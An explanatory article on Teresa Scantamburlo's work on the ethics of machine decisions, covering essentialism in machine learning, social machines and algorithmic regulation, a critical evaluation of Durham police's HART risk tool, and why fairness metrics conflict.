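# Teresa Scantamburlo on the ethics of machine decisions and European attitudes to AI

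## Scantamburlo's career and her account of machine learning and AI

Teresa Scantamburlo is an Italian researcher in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Trieste. Her main subject is the machine decision, which is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or substantially guides, by a rule it has learned from data. Banks, police forces and online platforms rely on such decisions, and she asks what would make them legitimate. She has examined a risk tool used by the Durham police in England, the measurement of fairness, and the training of people who supervise algorithms. With six colleagues, she surveyed what people in eight European countries know and think about AI. She did nearly all of this work with co-authors.

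She came to computing from philosophy. Her doctorate in computer science is from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, where Marcello Pelillo supervised her thesis, *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (2013). According to a short Ca' Foscari biography, she then held postdoctoral posts at the European Centre for Living Technology in Venice and at the University of Bristol, and returned to Ca' Foscari as an assistant professor. At Bristol she worked on ThinkBIG, an EU-funded project on big data. In February 2025 she won the new Generali Chair in Responsible and Sustainable AI at Trieste, as the science festival Trieste Next reported, and the festival's programme for September 2026 still lists her in that post. Although the post is called a chair, the University of Trieste lists her as a fixed-term researcher in the Department of Mathematics, Informatics and Geosciences. Ca'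 Foscari still lists her as an adjunct professor.

She has also had a small part in European policy. She helped to pilot the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, voluntary principles that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. She sat on the working group for the EU's code on general-purpose AI, meaning models that serve many different tasks. The EU's binding law on AI is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The adopted version bans a few uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, and sets duties for other risky ones.

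### How a classifier learns

Many machine decisions rest on a classifier, a program that assigns a case to one of several categories. Suppose a bank wants to know which applicants will repay a loan, and has records of ten thousand past loans. Each record becomes a row of numbers, or features: income, existing debts, years at the current address. Each also carries a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". In one simple kind of classifier the program multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results,

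score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and predicts a default wherever the score passes a threshold. The weights start out arbitrary. The program compares its predictions with the labels, shifts the weights so as to reduce the errors, and repeats this until the errors stop falling. Šekrst and Skansi (2022), in *Machine learning and essentialism*, describe the result geometrically, as a boundary through a space whose axes are the features. Cases on one side of it get one label and cases on the other side get the other.

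This procedure does not identify causes. Years at the current address may predict repayment because people with steady jobs move less often. The weight on that feature is useful as long as the pattern holds. But an applicant who stays put to look creditworthy does not become better able to pay, and if rents rise and steady earners start to move, the rule becomes unreliable. The bank cannot tell a cause from a mere correlation using only a table of past loans. It would have to run an experiment or bring in assumptions from outside.

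A program with enough adjustable weights could memorise the ten thousand loans, making no errors on them but only guessing at the next one. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, train the program on the rest and count its errors on the cases it has not seen. Šekrst and Skansi compare this to a teacher setting an exam with new problems. The test detects memorising but little else. The held-back cases come from the same records as the training cases, so a good result is weak evidence of how the program would perform in another town or decade. It is no evidence of how the program would perform on the applicants whom the bank has always turned away, because they never had loans to repay.

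### The papers with Marcello Pelillo

In her early papers, Scantamburlo asked what kind of enterprise machine learning is. In *How Mature Is the Field of Machine Learning?* (2013), which also became a chapter of her thesis, she and Pelillo used a standard of maturity from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn held that a science matures when it acquires a paradigm. He used the word in two senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a concrete achievement that later researchers take as their model, as physicists did with Newton's mechanics. In the broad sense, it is all the commitments that researchers in a field share, including some so basic that nobody states them.

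In the narrow sense, the answer is clearly yes, since neural networks, for example, drew a large and lasting following. The broad sense required more analysis. Nearly every method in the field began by describing an object as a list of features. Pelillo and Scantamburlo traced this habit to essentialism, the doctrine, dating back to Plato and Aristotle, that a thing belongs to its kind because of certain essential properties. On this view, a classifier for cats succeeds by finding what all cats have in common. Other sciences had given up the doctrine. After Darwin, biologists stopped treating species as fixed types, and in the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people sort things by their likeness to a typical example, not by a checklist of properties.

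Pelillo and Scantamburlo thought that machine learning was beginning a similar change. Shapes and proteins are hard to describe by a list of features because the arrangement of their parts matters, and some researchers had begun to work directly from the similarity between pairs of objects. Such similarities need not behave like distances. A centaur looks like both a man and a horse, yet a man looks very little like a horse, whereas two towns that are both close to a third cannot be far apart. Methods that assume ordinary geometry are unreliable on data of this kind. Pelillo and Scantamburlo concluded that the field could count as mature even in Kuhn's broad sense, but that a shift from features to similarity was just beginning. They admitted that the new methods were scattered and still "far from seriously challenging the traditional paradigm".

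A small experiment elsewhere in the thesis bears on this, although Scantamburlo ran it to make a comparison with models from psychology. She tested several ways of grouping data on two standard data sets. On measurements of iris flowers from three species, dominant sets, a method that uses pairwise similarity, had an error of about 3%, against 17% for k-means, a common method that uses positions in feature space. On a set of points that form two shapes, dominant sets did worse, with an error of 38% against 22%. Two data sets are too few to settle the question, but these results hardly suggest that similarity-based methods are better in general.

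In a published reply, Šekrst and Skansi accept that some kinds of machine learning are linked to essentialism but deny it for others, often including deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers. They mainly argue that when a program learns from labelled examples, anything that looks like the essence of a category comes from the labels, which people wrote. A classifier's success is therefore not evidence that nature contains essences, and choosing between features and similarity is only choosing a tool. Pelillo and Scantamburlo could accept most of this, because their claim was about what researchers assume. The reply is a stronger objection to their use of biology and physics as precedents, because the field has no error to outgrow if features are only a tool.

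Later developments don't fit either account neatly. Deep learning still uses lists of numbers, but the network learns its own features instead of relying on ones people picked by hand. Today's language models weigh each word by its relation to the words around it. For decisions about people, the point about labels is probably more useful, because a program that sorts defendants into "high risk" and "low risk" is using categories that people created.

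The other early question was whether the field is a science or a branch of engineering. Theo Pavlidis, one of its founders, insisted that it was engineering; others saw a science of how people and machines generalise from examples. Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati (2015), in *Pattern recognition between science and engineering*, called the dispute a red herring because science and engineering have a "circular, symbiotic relationship". The thesis gives the longer argument. Neural networks began as an attempt to imitate the brain and became a commercial technique for reading zip codes. Bayesian statistics began as a theory of rational belief and became a practical tool, which psychologists then used to model how people categorise. Engineering also produces its own theories. The philosopher Mario Bunge called them "operative" theories, and his examples include theories of decision and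 of airways management, which use almost no physics. Ideas therefore move in both directions between science and engineering. This does not settle whether to judge a particular classifier by what it explains or by how well it serves its users, a question that arises again when the classifier makes decisions about people.

Scantamburlo's own interests moved from the epistemology of machine learning towards its ethics. In 2016 she and Pelillo gave a conference tutorial called *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: From Epistemology to Ethics*. They later edited *Machines We Trust* (2021), a collection of essays by computer scientists, philosophers and others on trust, reliability and bias in AI. The essays share the problem of how to design systems that people can trust. Politi's review of the book, *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs* (2022), starts by distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and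 reliability. The distinction is useful because people can trust an untrustworthy machine, and a machine can reliably perform a task that nobody should have given it.

### How a platform can pursue a goal that no user chose

With Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist she worked with at Bristol, Scantamburlo moved from studying single classifiers to studying systems that include people. They adopted the term "social machine" from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, but changed its emphasis. They use it for any machine in which people carry out some of the steps and interact with one another through a fixed interface. Assembly lines and auctions are both examples.

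In *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021), Cristianini, Scantamburlo and the Bristol philosopher James Ladyman argue that some social machines are agents in their own right. For this argument, they define an agent as any system that can choose among actions and so affect at least one variable in its surroundings. An agent is autonomous if its internal states and past interactions determine its choices, with no outside controller. It has a goal if its choices bring about some outcome better, on average, than random choices would. These definitions don't require a mind, and an ant colony meets them.

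Their clearest example is the ESP game, an online game from the early 2000s. The software paired strangers at random, showed both the same picture and gave them points if they typed the same word. The players could not communicate, so their best strategy was to type the most obvious description. As they played, the system collected accurate labels for a huge number of images. According to the paper, 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images in a month. This must be a projection, because each pair would have to label nearly four pictures a minute, day and night, but the example does not depend on the figure.

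YouTube is the case that matters more. Take a viewer who wants to mend a dripping tap.

1. The site offers her a page of videos. She clicks on one, watches four minutes of it and ignores the rest.
2. The software records the click, the viewing time and the videos she passed over. She has not filled in any form, and may not know that she has supplied information at all.
3. It compares her history with those of other viewers and estimates which video is most likely to hold her attention next.
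4. Her response changes what the site will offer to the next person with a dripping tap.
5. Over an enormous number of such rounds, videos that hold people displace videos that do not, and the time people spend on the site goes up.

She wanted to stop her sink leaking. None of the viewers set out to raise total viewing time, and no single viewer could have prevented it. No engineer picked the video she saw, and the software could select it only because viewers' choices had shown what was worth watching. Cristianini and colleagues therefore place the system's intelligence in the interaction between viewers and software, not in the algorithm. They contrast this with Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which is also a social machine but usually not an autonomous one, because a customer specifies each task from outside.

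### From platforms to the regulation of society

In 2013 the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments should regulate in the way such platforms do: fix a clear outcome, measure it in real time and adjust the rules accordingly. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On social machines for algorithmic regulation*, took him at his word and looked for the parts. They found that the parts already existed:

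- Reputation systems, in which users rate one another. On some Uber services a driver whose average fell below 4.6 stars out of five could lose access to the app.
- Credit scores. In the American FICO score, payment history counts for 35% and the amount owed for 30%.
- Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that sets the rules of a game so that selfish players produce the result the designer wants. eBay's auctions use it to find the buyer who will pay most, which is exactly what each buyer would like to hide.
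- Crowdsourced task-work, together with proposals for "social compilers", software that would split a large job into small tasks and hand them out to people and machines.
- Social scoring by the state. The Chinese county of Suining gave each citizen 1,000 points, took off 50 for a drunk-driving conviction and sorted people into classes from A to D. It dropped the classes after criticism in the state media. China's national plans at that time relied on blacklists and had no score.

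Together, these work like a thermostat. The system measures a person's conduct, compares it with a target and changes the person's score. The score affects which opportunities are open to the person, who adapts in response. Cristianini and Scantamburlo saw several dangers to human autonomy in this. An incentive can change what people do without their deliberating about it. People may also begin to judge themselves and their friends by the score. If having low-scoring friends lowers a person's own score, that person has a reason to avoid them, and people with the lowest scores lose contacts who might have helped them improve their position. Leaving also becomes harder as the system grows, because not having a score looks suspicious once most people have one. They call this effect "gravitational pull". The 2021 paper adds that a platform controls how it presents each choice and can infer a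 user's personality from the answers.

The support for these worries is uneven. There is good evidence that scores change conduct. Sociologists found that American universities hired staff to manage their rankings and rewrote internal rules to climb them, which also shows how a measure can stop reflecting what it was meant to represent. The claim that constant scoring weakens people's moral judgement is a conjecture, and the 2019 paper cites Aristotle and John Dewey in its support but no data. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, call loss of autonomy "the most elusive" of the usual complaints against recommender systems.

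### Whether such a system is an agent

The conclusion follows from the definitions, but the definitions may be too broad. Cristianini and Scantamburlo count a thermostat as goal-driven, so calling YouTube an agent in this sense means less than it seems to. They also adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", which makes it hard to tell a goal from a side effect. YouTube's data centres reliably give off heat, but nobody thinks that heating is what the site is for. A stricter test would be whether the system finds another way to the same result when one way is blocked. If the company removes one kind of gripping video and the system finds another kind that holds viewers just as long, then attributing a goal to it helps predict its behaviour. The production of heat fails this test, but a recommender that keeps learning from viewing time would probably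 pass it.

Autonomy is the weaker part of the claim, as an experiment from a few years earlier shows. Discover Society's *The social in the platform trap* (2017) reports on an automated account released on Twitter and Facebook to collect feedback on its messages. Because its makers refused to buy followers or build a fake network for it, the platforms' ranking systems gave it almost no visibility, and it went on repeating messages that hardly anyone saw. The account chose its own actions, but the platforms determined whether those actions had any effect. Whether a system counts as self-governing thus depends on what one counts as part of it. The same is true of YouTube, which runs itself if one counts only the software and its users, but has a goal that people set and can change if one also counts the company.

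The 2021 paper is inconsistent about who sets the goals of such systems. Its discussion of YouTube describes the goal as "externally set", perhaps to increase advertising revenue, but its conclusion says such systems pursue goals "not necessarily set by their designers". The two descriptions may fit different things. The company chose to maximise attention, but it presumably did not choose the echo chambers and popularity bubbles that the paper lists among the results, and it may not know how to get rid of them. This difference matters for blame. Cristianini and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to hold a company to account for false news on a system it cannot steer, and they leave the question open. But a firm that cannot steer its system in detail can still change the target, slow the system down or switch it off, and it can be held to account for not doing so.

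## The Durham police risk tool and four tests for machine decisions

The public can hold an organisation to account for its software only if outsiders can find out what the software does and object to it. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) include this requirement in a general account of legitimacy in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. Their chapter, written for a 2019 book on algorithmic regulation, deals mainly with criminal justice, where people cannot choose whether to deal with the organisation that judges them. They argue that a legitimate system must give people rational grounds to trust it, because nobody reviews most official decisions and the public has to rely on officials to apply principles such as equality before the law. It must also give people the means to distrust it, including access to the reasons for a decision and a way to challenge it.

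A custody officer has learned the principles that should guide a decision and can give reasons for it. A classifier's rule may not respect those principles, and people may not be able to read it. Scantamburlo and her co-authors therefore propose four tests for machine decisions: accuracy; fairness; transparency and accountability; and privacy and free expression. They apply the tests to the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed with the University of Cambridge.

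### How HART makes a forecast

After an arrest, a custody officer decides whether to prosecute the suspect, grant bail, drop the matter or deal with it out of court. HART was meant to inform that decision by forecasting what offences, if any, the suspect would commit over the next two years. "High risk" meant that the suspect was expected to commit a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. "Moderate" meant only lesser offences were expected, and "low" meant none. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that allowed those who completed it to avoid prosecution. Suspects with a high-risk forecast were not eligible.

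HART is a random forest, a classifier that combines decision trees, in this case 509 of them. Each tree is a series of questions about details such as the suspect's age or number of past violent offences, and ends in one of the three risk levels. HART's developers trained each tree on a different random sample from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using random subsets of the features. Each tree's result counts as one vote, and the level with the most votes becomes the forecast.

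Of the 34 features, 26 describe the suspect's record of offences and arrests, and three describe the current arrest. The others are age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports on the suspect, and two features based on postcode.

The vote can be very close. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, describes a suspect for whom 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. The forecast was low, and police later arrested the suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm, though a court found the suspect not guilty. Another suspect received 248 votes for high and 242 for moderate, and Durham police did not arrest that person again in the next two years. An officer who saw only the final label would not know how close the vote was.

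The developers also built in a preference for over-predicting risk. Senior officers decided that underestimating a suspect's risk (a "dangerous error") was worse than overestimating it (a "cautious error"), and the developers weighted the errors so that HART would make about two cautious errors for each dangerous one. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges in its guidance for police that a force has to justify such a preference. Data cannot settle the choice, because it is about who should be harmed by mistakes.

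### Accuracy

Urwin, who was head of criminal justice at the force, tested HART for a master's thesis. Her supervisor was Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who had built the model, so the evaluation was not independent. It did use fresh data, covering all 14,882 custody events from 2013 with a two-year follow-up for each. The table gives each combination of forecast and outcome as a share of all events.

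| What followed | HART said high | HART said moderate | HART said low | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious offence | 6.26% | 4.88% | 0.73% | 11.86% |
| Lesser offence only | 10.01% | 32.53% | 5.81% | 48.35% |
| No offence | 2.23% | 13.55% | 24.02% | 39.79% |
| All outcomes | 18.49% | 50.95% | 30.55% | 100% |

The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal and add up to 62.8%, below the 68.5% estimated from the records used to build the model.

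Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, so Scantamburlo and colleagues also report two measures for each risk level. Sensitivity is the share of cases truly in a category that the classifier puts there. HART identified 931 of the roughly 1,765 cases that led to a serious offence, a sensitivity of 52.75% for the high-risk category. Precision is the share of cases the classifier puts in a category that truly belong there. It was 33.83% for high risk, so about two in three people flagged as high-risk committed no recorded serious offence in the period, though most of them did commit a lesser one. Sensitivity and precision were much higher on the construction data, at 72.6% and 48.5% respectively.

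To judge whether 62.8% is good, one needs a baseline. Scantamburlo and colleagues imagine a guesser who knows how common each outcome is and picks labels at random in those proportions. The guesser is right when the label and the outcome happen to match:

0.1186² + 0.4835² + 0.3979² ≈ 0.41.

HART clearly beats the 41% baseline. Answering "moderate" every time would have been right in 48.35% of cases, and HART beats that too, by about 14 points. But always answering "moderate" would never identify a serious offender, so overall accuracy reveals little about how well a tool does the job the police wanted done. It is more useful to compare the rate of serious offences under each label with the overall rate. A serious offence followed about 12% of all custody events, 34% of high-risk forecasts and 2.4% of low-risk ones. HART did separate suspects by risk, even though most of its high-risk forecasts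 were wrong.

Some loss of accuracy on new data is normal, and Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that the cases had also changed, since recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham were rising during the follow-up. Urwin writes that the model responded by becoming more cautious, but the model itself had not changed; the same 509 trees were sorting a different set of cases. The results did not all shift towards caution either. The share of cases in which a suspect with a moderate forecast went on to a serious offence more than doubled, from 2.25% to 4.88%, although Urwin calls this a 54% increase.

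### The 98% claim

When HART was about to go live in May 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that the tool's low-risk forecasts were 98% accurate. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out in a footnote that the BBC misread this figure, which is the share of people forecast as low-risk who committed no serious offence. A low-risk forecast predicts no offence at all, and 78.6% of those forecasts were right. The BBC seems to have made the same mistake when it reported 88% accuracy for high-risk forecasts. About 88% of the people flagged as high-risk committed some offence, but only 34% committed a serious one.

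Even when read correctly, the 98% figure needs a baseline. No serious offence followed 88% of all custody events, so a force that labelled everyone low-risk could have said it was 88% sure of avoiding the worst mistake. A serious offence followed a low-risk forecast in only 108 cases, but it followed a moderate-risk forecast in about 726, which the 98% figure leaves out. The moderate group matters because it was the one eligible for Checkpoint.

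### What counted as an offence

All these results depend on the study's definition of reoffending, which was a new arrest by Durham police, whether or not a conviction followed. Urwin looked closely at three of the 108 cases in which a suspect labelled low-risk apparently committed a serious offence. Two ended with no further action, and the third ended in the acquittal described above. Conversely, a low-risk forecast could count as correct even if the suspect committed a robbery in another force's area.

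Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give two reasons to avoid arrests as a measure of reoffending. An arrest has not been tested in court, and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. HART's accuracy therefore depends partly on how well it predicts what the police will do. The Catalan prison tool studied in the paper counts only people who return to prison under a new sentence, which takes far more work to establish than an arrest.

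The published results also cover only one setting of the tool. Researchers often compare classifiers with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The thesis doesn't include one, so outsiders cannot tell how many additional serious offenders the force would have missed if it had flagged fewer people as high-risk. Without that information, they cannot properly debate the policy choice senior officers made.

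### Fairness

In the chapter, Scantamburlo and colleagues describe several ways to measure fairness between groups. One compares the share of each group that gets a given label, another compares precision, and others compare error rates. These measures can conflict, a problem Scantamburlo addresses in later work. All of them require figures for each group. HART's validation study did not provide these figures, so Scantamburlo and colleagues write that "no conclusion can be drawn".

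That is slightly too strong, because the thesis does give the gender split for each risk level. Men made up 77% of low-risk forecasts, 84% of moderate ones and 94% of high-risk ones. Combined with the size of each level, these figures imply that HART labelled men high-risk in about 21% of their custody events and women in about 7% of theirs. The gap may reflect a real difference in serious offending. The thesis does not give outcomes for men and women separately, so readers cannot tell whether HART made more mistakes about one sex. It also has no breakdown by ethnicity.

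Ethnicity was not among the 34 features, but postcode can stand in for it. Postcode can also create a feedback loop. If police pay more attention to areas with many high-risk forecasts, they make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. The developers replied that no single feature could determine a forecast, because each tree combines many of them. This does not answer the worry, because where the vote is 248 to 242, a feature can change the result by changing only a few trees' votes.

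One of the postcode features came from Mosaic, a marketing product that the credit-checking company Experian sells. It sorts households into types such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". The campaign group Big Brother Watch publicised this in April 2018 in *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions*. The force dropped Mosaic less than three weeks later, but Big Brother Watch (2019) learned this only after a long dispute over a freedom of information request. The preprint of the chapter, which cites an article from September 2018, still lists the feature as part of HART.

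### Transparency, accountability and privacy

The Mosaic episode illustrates what the chapter means by distrust. A campaign group outside the force obtained a fact and objected, and the force changed its tool. The suspects whom HART assessed were in a weaker position, because they could not contest a forecast unless they knew it existed. Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, drew on the Durham case for a checklist called ALGO-CARE, which covers whether an algorithm is only advisory and how the police notify people of its use. In 2022 the campaign group Fair Trials said it was still unclear whether Durham had ever told suspects about their forecasts.

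Publishing the code would not have solved this. HART contains more than 4.2 million decision points by its developers' count, or nearly 4.5 million according to the chapter. Nobody could read through them to find out why a suspect was labelled high-risk. Scantamburlo and colleagues also say that no such classifier, not even a simple weighted sum, can give a citizen a plain explanation of a decision. This seems too pessimistic. With a weighted sum, the police can list what each feature added to the score. With a forest, they could change one feature and rerun the case to see whether the forecast changes. A suspect who learned that a different postcode would have produced a moderate forecast would have something specific to challenge.

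The privacy test concerns which information a police force may use. Most of HART's data came from records the police already held, but the use of one input, the number of intelligence reports on a person, is doubtful. That number averaged about 71 in the high-risk group and fewer than two in the low-risk group, and HART used it regardless of whether the reports were true. Someone the police often suspected could therefore look more dangerous than someone they had never noticed.

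HART used no social media data, so the part of the test about free expression applies more to tools that might follow it. The chapter's example is New Orleans, where police used Palantir software to link people to gangs through their criminal histories and social media activity. People who know that the police may use their posts this way may stop speaking freely. The chapter also reviews techniques for anonymising data, but these mainly protect people whose records appear in a data set. They do little for the suspect in custody, whom the police must identify to make a forecast.

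Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that the four tests could form the basis of minimum requirements, but they set no thresholds. They do not say how accurate a tool must be, or what to do if greater accuracy requires more intrusive data. The tests show which questions the force had left unanswered, but they can't show whether using HART was better than relying on custody officers alone.

### HART against the custody officers

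From September 2016, Durham had its custody officers record their own forecasts without seeing HART's. In the first 888 cases that Urwin could compare, the forecasts matched 56% of the time. Officers predicted high risk in 6.4% of cases and HART in 15.1%. Officers agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high-risk forecasts.

In January 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported Barnes's preliminary results for people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. The report does not give the number of cases, so we cannot tell whether the 1.6-point gap is due to chance. The gap was larger for low-risk forecasts, where HART was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%.

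According to the same report, HART correctly predicted 89.8% of serious reoffenders and the officers 81.2%. These figures are hard to believe, because officers labelled only 6.4% of suspects high-risk in the early sample. If serious reoffending was as common as in 2013, they could have identified at most 54% of serious reoffenders, even if every high-risk label was right. The figures may measure something else, such as the share of serious reoffenders who were not labelled low-risk. Barnes was due to publish a full report that might have explained them, but none seems to have appeared.

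Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, cite a review of 31 studies to argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because unaided human judgement is also biased and is harder to inspect. The preliminary Durham results are weak evidence for that view, since HART's overall lead was so small. The results also come from comparing HART with officers working alone, although officers were meant to use it as advice. A better test would compare the decisions officers make with and without the forecast. The developers announced such a randomised experiment in 2017, but the 2022 report includes no results from it.

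Fair Trials later obtained figures on the tool's use. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021. It lists 3,292 high-risk forecasts, although its figures for the three risk levels add up to 400 more than its total for assessments. The group infers that people with a high-risk forecast were likely to have faced prosecution instead of rehabilitation. This cannot be true of all of them, because custody officers could not see the forecasts early in the period. The force has not released figures on how many people it prosecuted or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment.

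Fair Trials also calls an accuracy of 53.8% no better than flipping a coin, but HART chose among three levels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The comparison with always answering "moderate" is more damaging. If outcomes were distributed as in 2013, that answer would have been right about 48% of the time, only five or six percentage points below HART.

The force says it stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended, while Fair Trials says use continued until 2021. The force attributed this to the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet the requirements of ethical and legal oversight. Neither the force nor Fair Trials gives poor accuracy as the reason.

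## Fairness metrics, human judgement and oversight

Even if Durham had published HART's results for each ethnic group, critics would still have had to decide which results to compare. Researchers have proposed many formulas, known as fairness metrics, for such comparisons. *Non-empirical problems in fair machine learning* (Scantamburlo, 2021) argues that an organisation cannot choose between them using data alone.

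Scantamburlo draws on the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan, who distinguished empirical problems from conceptual ones. A discipline can solve an empirical problem with its own methods, as when a computer scientist measures how often a classifier makes mistakes about women and about men. A conceptual problem concerns whether such a solution is adequate, for example whether a gap in error rates is unjust, and solving it may take ideas from outside the discipline.

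Scantamburlo credits the empirical work with undermining the belief that algorithms are objective and giving researchers precise ways to measure and reduce discrimination. It also showed that some fairness metrics are incompatible.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

A hypothetical tool flags people who are likely to reoffend. The police apply it to two groups of 100 people. In group A 50 people will reoffend, and in group B 20 will. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 80% in both groups, so it finds four in five reoffenders, and four in five of the people it flags do reoffend.

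| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged (sensitivity) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend (precision) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Judged by sensitivity or precision, the tool treats the groups alike. But it is four times as likely to flag a person who will not reoffend if that person belongs to group A. This follows from arithmetic. If a share r of a group reoffends, then

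false alarm rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × r / (1 − r).

With sensitivity and precision both at 80%, everything before the last fraction comes to 0.2. The last fraction is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false positive rates are 20% and 5%. Provided the tool catches any reoffenders, the two rates can match only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool raises no false alarms.

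The developers could equalise the false alarm rates by wrongly flagging 12 more people in group B, but precision there would fall to 50% and nobody in group A would be better off. They could instead set a stricter threshold for flagging people in group A, which would wrongly flag fewer of them but miss more reoffenders.

Most group metrics belong to one of three families, as Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, explain:

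- Independence requires P(flagged | group) to be the same for every group, so the tool must flag equal shares.
- Separation requires P(flagged | outcome, group) to be the same. People who will reoffend must have equal chances of a flag in each group, and so must people who will not.
- Sufficiency requires P(outcome | flagged or not, group) to be the same, so that a flag, or the lack of one, means the same thing in each group.

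The imaginary tool fails all three, even though its sensitivity and precision are equal across groups.

A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to forecast reoffending, involved similar arithmetic. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Other researchers replied that its forecasts were about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

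### What the figures leave open

Scantamburlo first asks whether a formula can capture fairness. Nearly every fairness metric compares how one group fares with how another does. But people can also be treated unjustly regardless of how others are treated. A court that denied every defendant a hearing would satisfy any comparative metric. Detecting this kind of injustice requires a standard for what each person is owed, which a classifier that learns its rule from past cases does not supply.

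She then asks what trade-off is acceptable. She cites a simulation of American bail decisions in which a learned rule could either cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without more crime. The simulation shows which trade-offs are possible, but it can't determine how many prevented burglaries would justify taking away a year of someone's liberty. She argues that to decide this, people have to consider what punishment is for and what prison does to those inside. She adds that they need the virtue Aristotle called equity, the ability to adapt a general rule to a case it did not foresee. For example, a man who takes his neighbour's hose without asking, to put out a fire in his own house, breaks the rule against stealing, but punishing him would be unjust.

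She is less definite about who should decide. She lists governments, judges, citizens and prison services among those with a stake, but does not say whose view should prevail when they disagree. Instead, she stresses the process. She considers fairness what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a wicked problem, which has no final solution and which people can only "re-solve" again and again. She concludes that listening to minorities and other stakeholders is "even more important than the resulting outcome".

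This goes too far for decisions about liberty. Someone whom a court wrongly detains gains little from knowing that the court consulted widely about its error rates. Consultation can also let the majority choose the metric that suits it. These objections do not affect her more modest point that an organisation has to choose a metric and should give reasons for its choice. The figures narrow the choice more than she suggests, since a committee has a strong reason to reject an option if it knows that option would flag 12 more harmless people.

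### Fair decisions and fair predictions

Scantamburlo and two researchers in Zurich, Joachim Baumann and Christoph Heitz, then asked who inside an organisation should make these choices. They argue that a prediction affects people only when somebody uses it to make a decision, and that the same prediction can lead to different decisions, so a prediction is neither fair nor unfair in itself.

Their example is a bank. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays. The bank earns α if the applicant repays and loses β if not, and it could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. Lending is worthwhile if

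pα − (1 − p)β > γ, which means p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose the bank earns €10 on a repaid loan, loses €50 on a default and could earn €2 elsewhere. It should lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 52/60, or about 87%. If it raises its interest rate and earns €20 per repaid loan, the threshold falls to 52/70, or about 74%. Suppose also that in one group of 100 applicants, 60 are above the higher threshold and another 20 are between the two, while in a second group of the same size the numbers are 30 and 45. The bank approves 60 and 30 people at the higher threshold, but 80 and 75 at the lower one. With the same prediction model, the gap between the groups' approval rates shrinks from 30 percentage points to five.

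The paper therefore divides the work between two roles. The decision-maker, such as a bank manager, must specify what to predict, which groups to protect, which fairness metric to apply and how much profit to give up for it. The prediction-modeler, often a data scientist in another department or company, must supply probabilities instead of just labels, and evidence of how well the model performs. If fairness matters, the modeler must also check that a predicted 80% corresponds to an actual rate of 80% in each group, and show how each group's members are spread across the range of probabilities. HART gave custody officers only labels, which was too little information by this standard.

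Both roles require data on who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally let the providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, amended the Act to extend this permission to organisations that use the systems, where strictly necessary. That fits the paper's argument, since the user usually makes the decision.

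For several common metrics, the most profitable rule that satisfies the metric sets a different threshold for each group. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying may then get different answers, which many people would call unfair. Requiring equal precision can even lead a bank to reject a group's most reliable applicants. Suppose 90% of a group would repay, but the bank has to match a precision of 80% in another group. Accepting the most reliable applicants would give a precision of at least 90%, so the best rule, according to a proof the paper cites, accepts only applicants below a cut-off. The paper does not comment on this rule, but the rule supports Scantamburlo's view that a metric cannot replace judgement, since a bank could satisfy the metric and still treat people absurdly.

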